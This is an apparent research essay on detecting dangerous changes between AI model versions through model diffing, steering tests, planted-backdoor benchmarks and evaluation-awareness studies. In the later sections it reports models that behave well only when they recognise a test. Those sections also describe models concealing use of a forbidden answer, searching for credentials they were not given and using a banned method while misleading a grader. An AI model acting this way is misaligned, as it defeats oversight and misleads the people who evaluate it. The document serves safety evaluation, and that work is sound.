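Small changes add up. Suppose a model's tendency to hide mistakes rises by 0.3 on some scale in each of ten steps, and reviewers investigate only if it changes by more than 1 in a single step. They never investigate, even though the total rise is 3. If they had compared each checkpoint with the original reference model, they would have seen a change of 1.2 at the fourth step and stopped to investigate.

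Random changes are less of a problem because they partly cancel. Ten random changes of 0.3 would typically add up to about 0.3 × √10, or 0.95. The danger comes from steady pressure in one direction, such as a reward that always slightly favours hiding mistakes.

Training changes models gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one training step changes a layer's activations by at most $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradient, and $L$ is an upper bound on how strongly the activations respond to a change in the weights. After $T$ steps, the limit is $T \eta L G$. If one step can change the activations by at most 0.0001, then 10,000 steps can change them by at most 1. In the Qwen model that Du and colleagues studied, the overlap between the active latents and those of the base model fell smoothly from 100% to 71.6%,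 with an average drop of 2.4 percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints.

Matching features from one checkpoint to the next can go wrong in the same way. Stecher and colleagues accepted a match if the two features' activity had a correlation of at least 0.5. After two successive matches at exactly 0.5, the correlation between the first feature and the last could be as low as −0.5. To guard against this, they also compared their long-lived features directly with the final checkpoint.

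Smaller steps are also harder to check. Kassem and colleagues argue that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of at least one. Keeping the overall chance at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per comparison, and that stricter threshold would miss more real changes.

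The remedy is to compare every checkpoint with the fixed reference model as well as with its neighbour. One crosscoder can make both comparisons if the developer trains it on all the models together. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes this approach for models trained on a series of tasks, where it follows each feature's direction from one task to the next. The developer should set the limit on total change in advance and keep the same reference model after approving a checkpoint.

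That limit should apply to what features respond to and what they cause, because their directions can change harmlessly. In Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues found that many features' directions kept drifting after their meanings had settled. Comparing with the fixed reference model also produces the full list of new features again. The developer still has to account for each one, though the small comparisons help show when it appeared.

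If the developer trained the successor from scratch, no chain of checkpoints connects it to the reference model that reviewers approved. Its early checkpoints are close to random, so comparing neighbouring checkpoints shows when a feature formed but not how the successor differs from the reference model.

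## Testing what the unexplained features do

In the invented example, tracing left 112 latents that no skill explains. To learn whether any of them is dangerous, the developer has to change each one while the model runs and see what happens. The developer could test all 112 this way, but a successor with a new architecture can have thousands of unexplained latents, so reviewers need a quick way to decide which to test first.

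### Screening, then verifying

Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic labels to choose latents and steering to check them. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Claude 4.1 Opus read the ten passages on which a latent was most active and wrote a short label for it.
2. Claude then received the label with 20 passages, ten strongly activating and ten random, and decided which ones fitted. The latent counted as interpretable if Claude got at least 16 right.
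3. Claude flagged latents that seemed related to harm, using a list that included censorship, deception, violence and medical misinformation.
4. The researchers steered with latents that looked promising and watched for a clear change in the model's answers.
5. For the main features, they steered the model on 30 prompts written for the purpose, and Claude scored the answers.

The automatic part took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each pair of models. A useless label would rarely pass the second step, since random guessing gets 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time.

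| Model | Compared with | Reserved latents | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Presented with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | about 6,550 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | about 6,550 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | a DeepSeek model | about 6,550 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| A DeepSeek model | GPT-OSS-20B | about 6,550 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

Of the four Qwen latents, one concerns the Chinese Communist Party's line in general, and the others concern Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's foreign lending. The Llama latent produces claims that the United States is superior to other countries. GPT-OSS-20B has the copyright latent and another that produces statements that the model is ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model has its own latent for the Party's line.

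That is 8 latents out of 1,063 flagged. The researchers presented only the clearest cases, so others might also have passed, but they report that most exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some latents, including a Qwen latent for the origins of COVID-19 and a Llama latent for Native American history, had promising labels but no consistent effect. The researchers suspect that these are details of broader features or are only correlated with them. A reviewer who relied on labels alone would have reported far too many differences.

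The researchers already suspected from earlier work that the political differences existed, so finding them is weaker evidence that the method works than finding the copyright latent, which they did not expect. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied this crosscoder to frontier models, although it had used other diffing methods when assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What steering can show

The researchers tested Qwen's party-line latent with 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. They steered at strengths from −4 to 4, where 1 equals the latent's highest activation in the training text. Claude rated each answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with the Chinese government's positions, and separately for coherence. Amplifying the latent raised the agreement score and suppressing it lowered the score, while the answers stayed coherent. The same intervention had almost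 no effect on Llama.

They also checked that Llama's latent was specifically about the United States, not national pride in general. When they amplified it and asked Llama to describe India, the model described the United States instead.

The evidence is stronger for Qwen's latent than for Llama's. Suppressing the party-line latent changed Qwen's answers, so Qwen normally relies on it. Suppressing Llama's latent had no notable effect. Amplifying it did change Llama's answers, but the researchers used 4 to 10 times its highest natural activation in the published examples about other countries. The latent can clearly push Llama into praising the United States, but Llama's ordinary answers may not depend on it. A developer should therefore report the results of amplifying and suppressing a latent separately, and include amplification at strengths that occur naturally.

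Amplifying a latent can make a model do something it otherwise wouldn't. Kassem and colleagues studied a model that had learned false facts about baking, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers amplified the corresponding latent.

A steering test can also miss a real effect if the prompts give it no chance to appear. Steering a latent for hiding mistakes would probably have no visible effect on a prompt like "Tell me something", because there is no mistake to hide. The developer should steer the successor on tasks that use its new skills and that it sometimes fails.

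The number of prompts also matters. If a latent changes the answer to 5% of suitable prompts, a test with 30 of them will miss the effect about 21% of the time. If it changes only 1%, the test will miss the effect about 74% of the time.

### How reliably the search finds the same features

Anthropic reports that the search found the party-line feature in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. One run reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% and differed only in their random seeds. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two of those last three runs.

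The search found the party-line feature in all three matched runs, but even this is weak evidence that it finds the feature reliably. If each run had only a 37% chance of finding it, all three would still do so about 5% of the time. The search found narrower features less consistently. Across all five runs, for example, it found the Taiwan feature only twice and the Chinese lending feature three times. A harmful feature that affects only a few situations may be more like these than like the broad party-line feature.

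### What reviewing a sample can establish

When there are too many latents to test, a developer may draw a random sample. Suppose reviewers examine 300 of 6,550 exclusive latents and find nothing concerning. To find the largest share of concerning latents that is still plausible, one can solve for the share $p$ at which a sample of 300 would miss them all 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

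This gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%, or about 65 of the 6,550 latents, so the set could still contain dozens of dangerous ones. To rule out a group of five with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to examine about 2,950 latents. To rule out even one, they would have to examine about 6,220, or 95% of the set.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every concerning latent they examine. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2%, or 130 latents.

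To bound the number of concerning latents the screening missed, a developer needs to test a separate random sample of the unflagged latents, including those that failed the interpretability test. Testing all 251 of Qwen's flagged latents wouldn't show how many of the other 6,300 are concerning, because the flagged ones aren't a random sample.

A sample is therefore of limited use for the "what is new is bounded" version of the argument. It can put an upper limit on the estimated number of concerning latents, but one may be enough to cause serious harm, so the developer would also need evidence about how much damage a single latent could do.

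### Why labels fail on unfamiliar concepts

A label describes the text on which a latent is active, which may give little idea of what the latent does. Claude's label for Qwen's party-line latent refers to human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists. The latent helps Qwen avoid these subjects, but a reviewer who read only the label might expect it to help Qwen discuss them. Another latent makes GPT-OSS-20B announce that it is ChatGPT, but its label refers to descriptions of OpenAI as a non-profit organisation or a company.

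These subjects were at least familiar. Labels are likely to be worse for concepts that are new to both the labelling model and the human reviewers, and a more capable successor may have many such concepts.

A successor that is very good at proving theorems might have a latent for gaps in a proof that a reader is likely to overlook. Such a latent could help the model fix its mistakes or hide them. The labelling model might not notice the gaps, so it would call the latent "mathematical proofs". That label would pass the interpretability test, since proofs are easy to distinguish from random web pages and chats. The latent would then look like an ordinary part of the new skill, and nobody would flag it.

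The labelling model might instead find no pattern, in which case the latent would fail the test and be counted as uninterpretable, as 800 of Qwen's active latents were. The list of harms used for flagging includes a category for any other concerning behaviour, but that helps only if the labelling model can interpret the behaviour well enough to flag it.

The developer could catch some vague labels by replacing the ten random passages with similar ones on which the latent is inactive, such as proofs without gaps. The label "mathematical proofs" would then fit all 20 passages, so a judge relying on it would get only ten right. An expert in the subject could examine latents whose labels fail this test. The developer should also steer with some latents whose labels sound harmless, since screening by label would never select them.

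### How well diffing finds planted changes

Researchers can measure how much a method misses by planting a known change in a model. Kassem and colleagues did this with ten fine-tuned models. Two had learned false facts, one concealed the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice had made the other six harmful more generally.

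Their method, Delta-Crosscoder, sets aside 20% of the dictionary for features that both models share. It adds a term to the loss that makes the other latents account for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\left\|\left(a^{\text{new}} - a^{\text{ref}}\right) - \sum_{i \notin I_{\text{sh}}} f_i \left(d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{ref}}\right)\right\|^2$$

Part of the training text is answers that the two models wrote, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect. The researchers then examined only the three latents with the highest $R$. A method succeeded on a model if steering a latent and reading the passages that most activated it both linked it to the planted change.

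Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with permanently shared latents on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents per token on four. As a control, the researchers also used Delta-Crosscoder to compare Llama with an identical copy. Every non-shared latent had an $R$ between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't falsely identify any features as exclusive to one model.

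The choice of prompts also mattered a lot for the model that preferred cats. Steering with its latent had weak and inconsistent effects on responses to general prompts, but when the researchers asked the model for its favourite animal, suppressing the latent made it answer that it didn't have one.

Each of these models had learned only one narrow thing, so few other changes could have pushed the planted one out of the top three. In an upgrade with 400 exclusive latents, a harmful one would have less than a 1% chance of being in the top three if its rank were random. Ten successes out of ten are therefore weak evidence of how often the method would find a harmful change in a more capable successor.

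*Diff Mining* tested a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The modified Llama was then trained to hide these beliefs. The researchers ran it and the original model on ordinary web text and counted which tokens most often had the largest increases in score from the original to the modified model.

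The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the planted beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, reflected the planted belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The choice of text affected which tokens the method found. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which related to a belief about probabilities.

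A list of tokens gives a reviewer a topic to investigate, but it doesn't show what the model does with it. For example, "chocolate" alone doesn't reveal the belief about recipes. If a tendency to hide mistakes has no characteristic vocabulary, this method could miss it entirely.

New skills produce their own tokens. When the researchers compared Llama 70B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the most frequent tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". If that training had also introduced something harmful, these tokens could have pushed the evidence of it down the list. Grouping tokens that tend to rise together may help. In a model with planted false facts about cakes and programming, this produced a separate group for each subject, although "Cake" also appeared in the programming group.

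The researchers also diluted the planted training data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method still found more relevant tokens than one based on activation differences. But ordinary text doesn't teach the model a broad new skill, so this isn't a test of a capability gain either.

The tests of *Diff Mining* and Delta-Crosscoder did not include changes designed to evade detection. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes such changes in its comparison of several diffing methods on models with planted backdoors. Some of the backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, while others insert a topic into otherwise normal answers.

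Measuring the detection rate for the unexplained features would still require successors that gain a harmful tendency during a real upgrade. A developer could train several successors on the same large programming course but give only half of them a tendency to hide failed tests. The developer could use the other half to measure the false-alarm rate in the same experiment.

### Comparing what the models write

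A developer can also compare the models' answers without using their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. In one, a language model described the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, then grouped similar descriptions. In the other, a separate model read the answers, and a sparse autoencoder on that model identified features that were active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

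The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well. The language model described behaviour in more general terms, while the features often corresponded to details such as particular punctuation marks. Neither method looked inside the models under comparison, so this result doesn't show that comparing answers works as well as a crosscoder.

When one model had been trained to give risky financial advice, the language model correctly reported that the trained model's advice was more harmful. That difference appeared on only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). A rarer tendency could easily have appeared on none of them.

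Both methods failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. They detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but they missed the assumption, which was never stated in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals might have found it.

Agents can search more widely by writing their own prompts. Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" that question two models for up to ten rounds, test their own guesses and report the differences that the tests support. They rarely reported differences between identical models. When the researchers planted small changes, such as a different style of indentation in code, the diffing agents almost always did better than similar agents that could question only one model. The diffing agents were better at finding the new behaviour than at working out what triggered it.

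The team also compared real Gemini models with their successors, which is closer to the upgrades that concern safety reviewers. The agents found that Gemini 3 Flash could write text of an exact length, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do. The newer model also kept using the name "Elias Thorne" in stories. In another pair, the newer model sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the older one refused. Comparing answers can therefore reveal new skills, harmless habits and safety problems in real successors. But nobody knows all the differences between these models, so nobody can calculate how many the agents missed.

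The agents also failed to find the assumption about gender in Gemma. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training had caused other, more noticeable changes. An upgrade that adds many skills would cause even more such changes, and a developer can't dismiss a missed problem because other changes were more noticeable.

Some hidden behaviours may leave almost no trace in a model's answers. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes ten attacks designed to make models reveal a hidden behaviour, with 100 answers per model for each attack. Models with the behaviour revealed it no more often than the controls.

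For the 112 unexplained latents, a developer could combine both approaches by giving a diffing agent the successor and a copy with one latent suppressed. Any difference the agent finds must come from that latent or from chance, and the agent can look for it without a label. If one comparison in 50 gave a false alarm, testing all 112 latents would produce about two, so the developer should repeat any positive result with new prompts and compare it with the effect of suppressing a random latent of similar strength.

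## Judging features that serve both a skill and a dangerous tendency

In the invented example, 25 of the successor's new latents supported programming but also changed something else. The developer knows which skill these latents serve, but they could still be the most dangerous ones on the list, because a model can use the same feature for useful work and for harm.

The best-documented case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This reflects better understanding, since a model that understands situations well should notice when one is staged. It also weakens behavioural tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass and may still do harm in use.

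### What grew while Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the finished model with an early snapshot from the same training run, taken during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others. They then ran the early and final models on several sets of text and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.

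Some of the text came from honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Several features for fake or fictional material were among the ten whose activity had risen most on these scenarios. One of them responds to false statements and invented terms, and makes the model more likely to write words such as "fake" and "fraud". It ranked first on two of the four sets of scenarios. Feature activity barely changed on ordinary documents.

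For one set, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't have caused the rise there.

A dictionary trained on one snapshot can't show that a feature is new. Anthropic thinks the ability to recognise tests may have existed near the start of post-training and then become more prominent. If so, the model came to use existing features more, and a reviewer who looked only at latents exclusive to one model would have missed them.

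Anthropic also compared outputs, both within the run and between model generations, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the older model. The method, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the difference between two models' scores $z$ for each possible next token:

$$z^{\text{amp}} = z^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{new}} - z^{\text{old}})$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the new model, −1 gives the old one, and 1 doubles the difference between them. The amplified model mentioned being in a test more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often sooner. It was also blunter, probably because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to flatter users less.

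### What suppressing the features did

To find out whether test awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time. Four were features from the comparison, six were features they had found in other ways, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one.

| Test | Runs in which the unaltered model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, one direction suppressed |
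|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0 | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on these mentions and never led to a harmful action. The experiments by Shi and colleagues lacked this kind of control.

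In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed a direction for "testing", the model deleted the files. An unstated awareness of being tested may therefore have affected its original refusal.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over earlier models, because even in the worst case under suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence for this is strong on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 took harmful actions over 40% of the time. It is weaker on the honeypots, where Sonnet 4.5's worst-case rate of 9% is too close to Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% to tell them apart with 100 prompts. Sonnet 4 was also tested without any suppression, so its own awareness of tests may have improved its score. A fairer comparison would suppress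 the same kind of feature in both models.

Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception. The altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent.

A feature for fake or suspicious content presumably also helps a model detect fraud. Another possible explanation is therefore that suppressing it makes the model less likely to detect wrongdoing in general, whether or not it is in a test. Anthropic can't rule out that its directions mix test awareness with good conduct, but considers this less likely given what they represent. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the direction for fictional scenarios also increased several kinds of misbehaviour. This supports Anthropic's view, because the prompts used to derive that direction don't mention wrongdoing.

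The features matter less without steering. In 1,000 honeypot runs of the early snapshot, their activity predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance.

### How far awareness can distort a test

Suppose the model treats a share $a$ of its test runs as tests. It takes harmful actions at a rate $p$ in those runs and at a rate $q$ in the others. The measured rate is then:

$$m = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

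If $a$ is 80%, $p$ is 0 and $q$ is 5%, the measured rate is 1%. In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 5%. If $a$ is 100%, as it seems to have been on research sabotage, the measured rate contains no information about $q$.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test helps only a little. If 20 of the 100 honeypot runs were left and none included a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound). The model could also have recognised the test in some of those 20 runs without saying so. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for one set of scenarios. Because the model had so often recognised them as tests, Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

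### Later Claude models

Anthropic removed honeypot-like scenarios from the training of its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports another comparison within a single training run, between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. This comparison was unsupervised, meaning that the researchers inspected the ten features that had risen most on each test instead of choosing in advance which features to look for.

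A feature for narrative storytelling ranked second on the blackmail test, second on a test that tempts the model to frame someone for a crime, and eighth on research sabotage. The model may have come to treat these scenarios as stories or roleplay, but Anthropic says the significance is unclear. In another test, which instructed the model to mislead a user, the features that rose included two for prompt injection, an attack that inserts unauthorised instructions into a model's input. The model may have learned to decline such instructions by treating them as attacks. If so, features for spotting manipulation helped it avoid misleading the user.

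The UK AI Security Institute compared an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, a model from an earlier generation. Without reasoning, the share of runs in which the model mentioned, unprompted, that it was being tested fell from 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling tests from real use when the testers asked it directly.

That fall reversed later in training, when Opus 4.5 began to mention tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 had. Anthropic suspects that one cause was training the model to think about why a user might be asking for something, which is a useful skill. Suppressing test awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, and on some tests random features had about as much effect.

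The 2026 cards mostly compare finished models, and they don't describe a steady climb:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, mostly unspoken. Suppressing it in an early version moderately increased misbehaviour, chiefly compliance with misuse.
- In June, Anthropic described awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always spoken, as it had been in Opus 4.8.
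- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, reports significantly more spoken awareness than in earlier models, in about 6% of audit transcripts, but only modest effects on behaviour.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, puts spoken awareness in line with earlier models.

These percentages don't form a series, because the audits and the units of measurement differ.

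The September card also shows that recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. The researchers examined transcripts that their monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot, using a tool that translates activations into sentences. In some transcripts, the sentences described the situation as fake, and the model took an unauthorised action anyway. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test could therefore do harm it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic now measures this risk separately and found it much lower in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5.

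### Other skills with two uses

Finding flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. A feature that represents a missing security check could be identical whether the model then writes a patch or an attack. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive work.

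Modelling what other people believe is another such skill. A tutor uses it to find out what a pupil has misunderstood, and a liar uses it to choose a believable lie. An early version of Mythos Preview once accidentally saw an answer it had instructions not to read. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the range of uncertainty around it, reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". This required estimating what a reader would find suspicious. An honest writer makes similar estimates to avoid misleading people.

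Some features can encourage or discourage the same behaviour within one task. When an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had not been given, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model stuck to ordinary methods, but amplifying it also reduced the searching because the model refused to continue more often. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and something like disapproval of it. In other settings, moderate amplification of such features made misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification made it rarer. A developer who removed this feature because of its label might also remove a safeguard.

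### Testing when the model uses a feature, and for what

To judge whether a feature like this is dangerous, the developer has to find out when the model uses it and for what, not just what it represents.

One can start by measuring how often the feature is active in ordinary use. In 465 real coding sessions with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, compared with 7.6% in the audits. This suggests the model doesn't treat everything as a test. But the coding sessions probably involved lower stakes than the audits, and Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in serious real situations.

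Even a rate of 0.3% can matter. If one turn in 1,000 were a test and these rates applied, about 97% of the turns in which the model seemed to suspect a test would come from real use.

The comparison is fairer if the test material resembles real use. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic calculated the probability that a randomly chosen audit transcript would score higher for test awareness than a randomly chosen real one, where 50% is chance. Using probes on the model's activations, the researchers could distinguish fully simulated audits from real sessions, but they couldn't distinguish audits built from real sessions. When they asked the model to rate how realistic each transcript was, its ratings distinguished both kinds of audit from real use, but not invented tasks that ran in a real coding environment. A developer who relied on only one of these measures could wrongly conclude that a test was realistic.

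The next check is whether the feature is active when the task doesn't need it. A feature for deception will naturally be active when the model reads a crime novel. While monitoring Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was unusually high, then set aside groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

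The developer can then vary the task. Suppose a successor has a feature for software flaws, with these invented results:

| Task | Turns with the feature active |
|---|---|
| Find the flaws in a program | 90% |
| Write an ordinary program | 4% |
| Write an ordinary program when a permission check blocks the work | 35% |

The last row needs investigating. The model may be working out why the check failed, or it may be looking for a way around the check. An average over all programming work would hide the problem, because if one ordinary task in 100 runs into such a block, the average rises only from 4% to 4.3%.

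A feature being active when the task doesn't obviously need it isn't proof of harm. In one audit, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned grading, but the model's translated activations described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model still handled the conversation well and kept directing the user towards a therapist and other people.

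The developer can run a removal test that scores the skill and the harmful behaviour separately. If suppressing the flaw feature makes the successor find fewer flaws and also evade permission checks less often, the feature contributes to both. The developer should also amplify the feature at several strengths because, as the credentials case shows, its effect may reverse.

It is easy to read too much into a feature's activity without an intervention to test its effect. An early version of Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a task, used them anyway and added an unused variable to indicate that it hadn't. The translated activations described this as a trick to fool a grader, but Anthropic did not test whether the representations caused the behaviour. In another case, Anthropic's sparse autoencoder had no latent for the model's unspoken reasoning about graders, perhaps because the dictionary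 was too small. Testing only the known latents would have missed that reasoning.

### Whether the reference model is still needed

One could object that none of these tests uses the reference model, since a developer can measure when a successor uses a feature without an earlier model. Anthropic's practice partly supports this objection. Ten of the 14 directions it suppressed in Sonnet 4.5 did not come directly from the comparison, and the model's increasing talk of tests was already a reason to investigate. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived all the test-awareness directions from contrasting prompts.

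Somebody still has to choose what to test. A successor has far too many features to test each one in every kind of situation, and prompts written to find test awareness will reveal only that. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also monitored a list of features chosen in advance, and saw no substantial rise in those for evaluation awareness or deception. The unsupervised comparison found the storytelling feature, which few people would have put on such a list. The two methods used different text, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the example shows how comparing models can suggest something to test that nobody had thought of.

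This reply works only if the comparison includes shared features. Storytelling and the recognition of fake material are hardly new concepts for a language model, but their activity changed in particular situations. The developer therefore has to list the features found in only one model and also rank the shared ones by how much their activity changed on each kind of task.

The reference model can also provide a baseline if the developer runs the same tests on it. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training, so reviewers can't approve a shared feature just because it was approved in the earlier model. The baseline can also mislead, because if both models can detect that they are being tested, both could score zero for harmful actions and still behave very differently in use.

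## Writing the additional argument into the safety case

After a capability gain, a developer can't claim that the comparison found nothing new. It can keep the premise that the reference model is acceptable for a stated use, but it has to replace the missing claim with six others:

1. The list of new features is sound. It has few false entries, and the comparison would probably have found any new feature that matters.
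2. Outside the unexplained remainder, every new feature supports a skill that the developer meant to teach.
3. Where a new feature could serve both a skill and a harmful purpose, the successor uses it only for legitimate tasks.
4. The unexplained remainder adds no more than a stated amount of risk.
5. Changes in shared features, and the loss of old ones, have not made the successor harmful.
6. Separate evidence about what the successor tends to do agrees with all this.

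If all six hold, the successor is acceptable for the same use, at no more than the stated extra risk.

Each claim needs evidence and a list of defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine the claim if true. The developer should write the defeaters down before seeing any results.

### Claims about the new features

Latent scaling, stitching and a control pair can show that the list of new features has few false entries. Showing that the list isn't missing many features is harder. One way is to plant known features in a test successor and count how many the comparison finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 68% to 99%, so it could still be missing almost a third of such features.

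Another way to estimate how many new features the crosscoder missed is to search with a second method and count how many of the features it finds were also found by the crosscoder. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose the crosscoder found 400 new features and the second method finds 100, of which 80 are among the 400. If the two methods work independently, the crosscoder finds about 80% of all new features, so there are about 500 in total. The two methods have found 420, which leaves about 80 that neither has found. The true total is probably higher, because both methods will tend to find the features that are active most often.

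The claim fails if the comparison text left out one of the successor's new skills. It is also in doubt if someone finds an important new feature by other means, such as investigating a user's complaint, and that feature isn't on the list.

The developer should support the claim about skills by reporting its removal tests and the rule for counting a latent as explained. An obvious defeater is a latent that helps only when automated tests grade the work, as 12 did in the invented example.

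A less obvious defeater is that the skill itself may be unwelcome. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview notes that the model's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity also makes it better at working around restrictions. Tracing a feature to "programming" therefore doesn't show that the feature is safe if the developer's measure of programming included getting past a permission check. The developer has to name the skills narrowly enough that a reviewer can object to a particular one.

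No test can show that the successor uses a feature *only* for legitimate tasks, so the developer should restate that claim as a rate. Suppose the developer runs the successor on 1,000 tasks in which a permission check blocks the work, and the successor never evades the check. The 95% upper bound on the rate of evasion is then about 0.3%. That bound covers all 25 of the example's two-use latents, because every evasion counts, whatever its cause. But it applies only to this kind of task, and the claim fails if one of the latents drives harmful behaviour in another kind.

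### Bounding the remainder

Reviewing a sample of the example's 112 unexplained latents can't put an upper bound on how much harm one of them could cause. A developer can get closer to such a bound by suppressing all 112 at once. Suppose the successor, given 2,000 tasks that offer a chance to do harm, takes a harmful action in 6 of them when unaltered and in 5 with the latents suppressed. The difference is 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.4. If the developer had set a limit of 0.5 points in advance, the unexplained latents would pass. Suppressing random groups of 112 latents would show how much of any difference comes simply from disturbing the model.

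Whether 0.5 points is a sensible limit depends on the harm. It might do for rude answers, but not for deleting security logs.

This test provides no evidence about latents that were never active during it. If 30 of the 112 were inactive on all 2,000 tasks, the bound applies only to the other 82. The developer should report how many were inactive, because a tendency that appears only in rare situations could go undetected in all the earlier checks.

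Some latents in the remainder may be safeguards, so releasing the successor with all of them suppressed could make it less safe, even though the removal tests suggest that its skills don't need them. For example, when researchers amplified a feature for risky code in Mythos Preview, the model became more likely to refuse. The successor would also need its own tests after suppression, because it would be a different model.

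### Claims about shared features and behaviour

The developer should rank the shared features by change in activity and repeat the interventions on any shared features that the reference model's approval depended on, such as those behind refusals. It also has to review the features that only the reference model has.

Even that won't reveal cases where the reference model was already willing to help with something harmful and the successor is now skilled enough to do it. To test for this, the developer can collect harmful requests that the reference model agreed to but lacked the skill to fulfil, and give them to the successor. If experts judge that the successor gives real help with 30 out of 200, the claim has failed, even though no feature changed.

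Separate evidence on propensity should come from methods that don't depend on the crosscoder. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) drew on simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside testing and some interpretability work. Such evidence has no value if the model trained on the test material, and less value if the model recognises tests.

A test suite can also fail to cover the behaviour that matters. Vending-Bench 2, which was not meant to measure alignment, revealed mildly concerning behaviour in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic would not have expected from its alignment assessment. A developer should therefore also check the results of its capability tests for bad behaviour.

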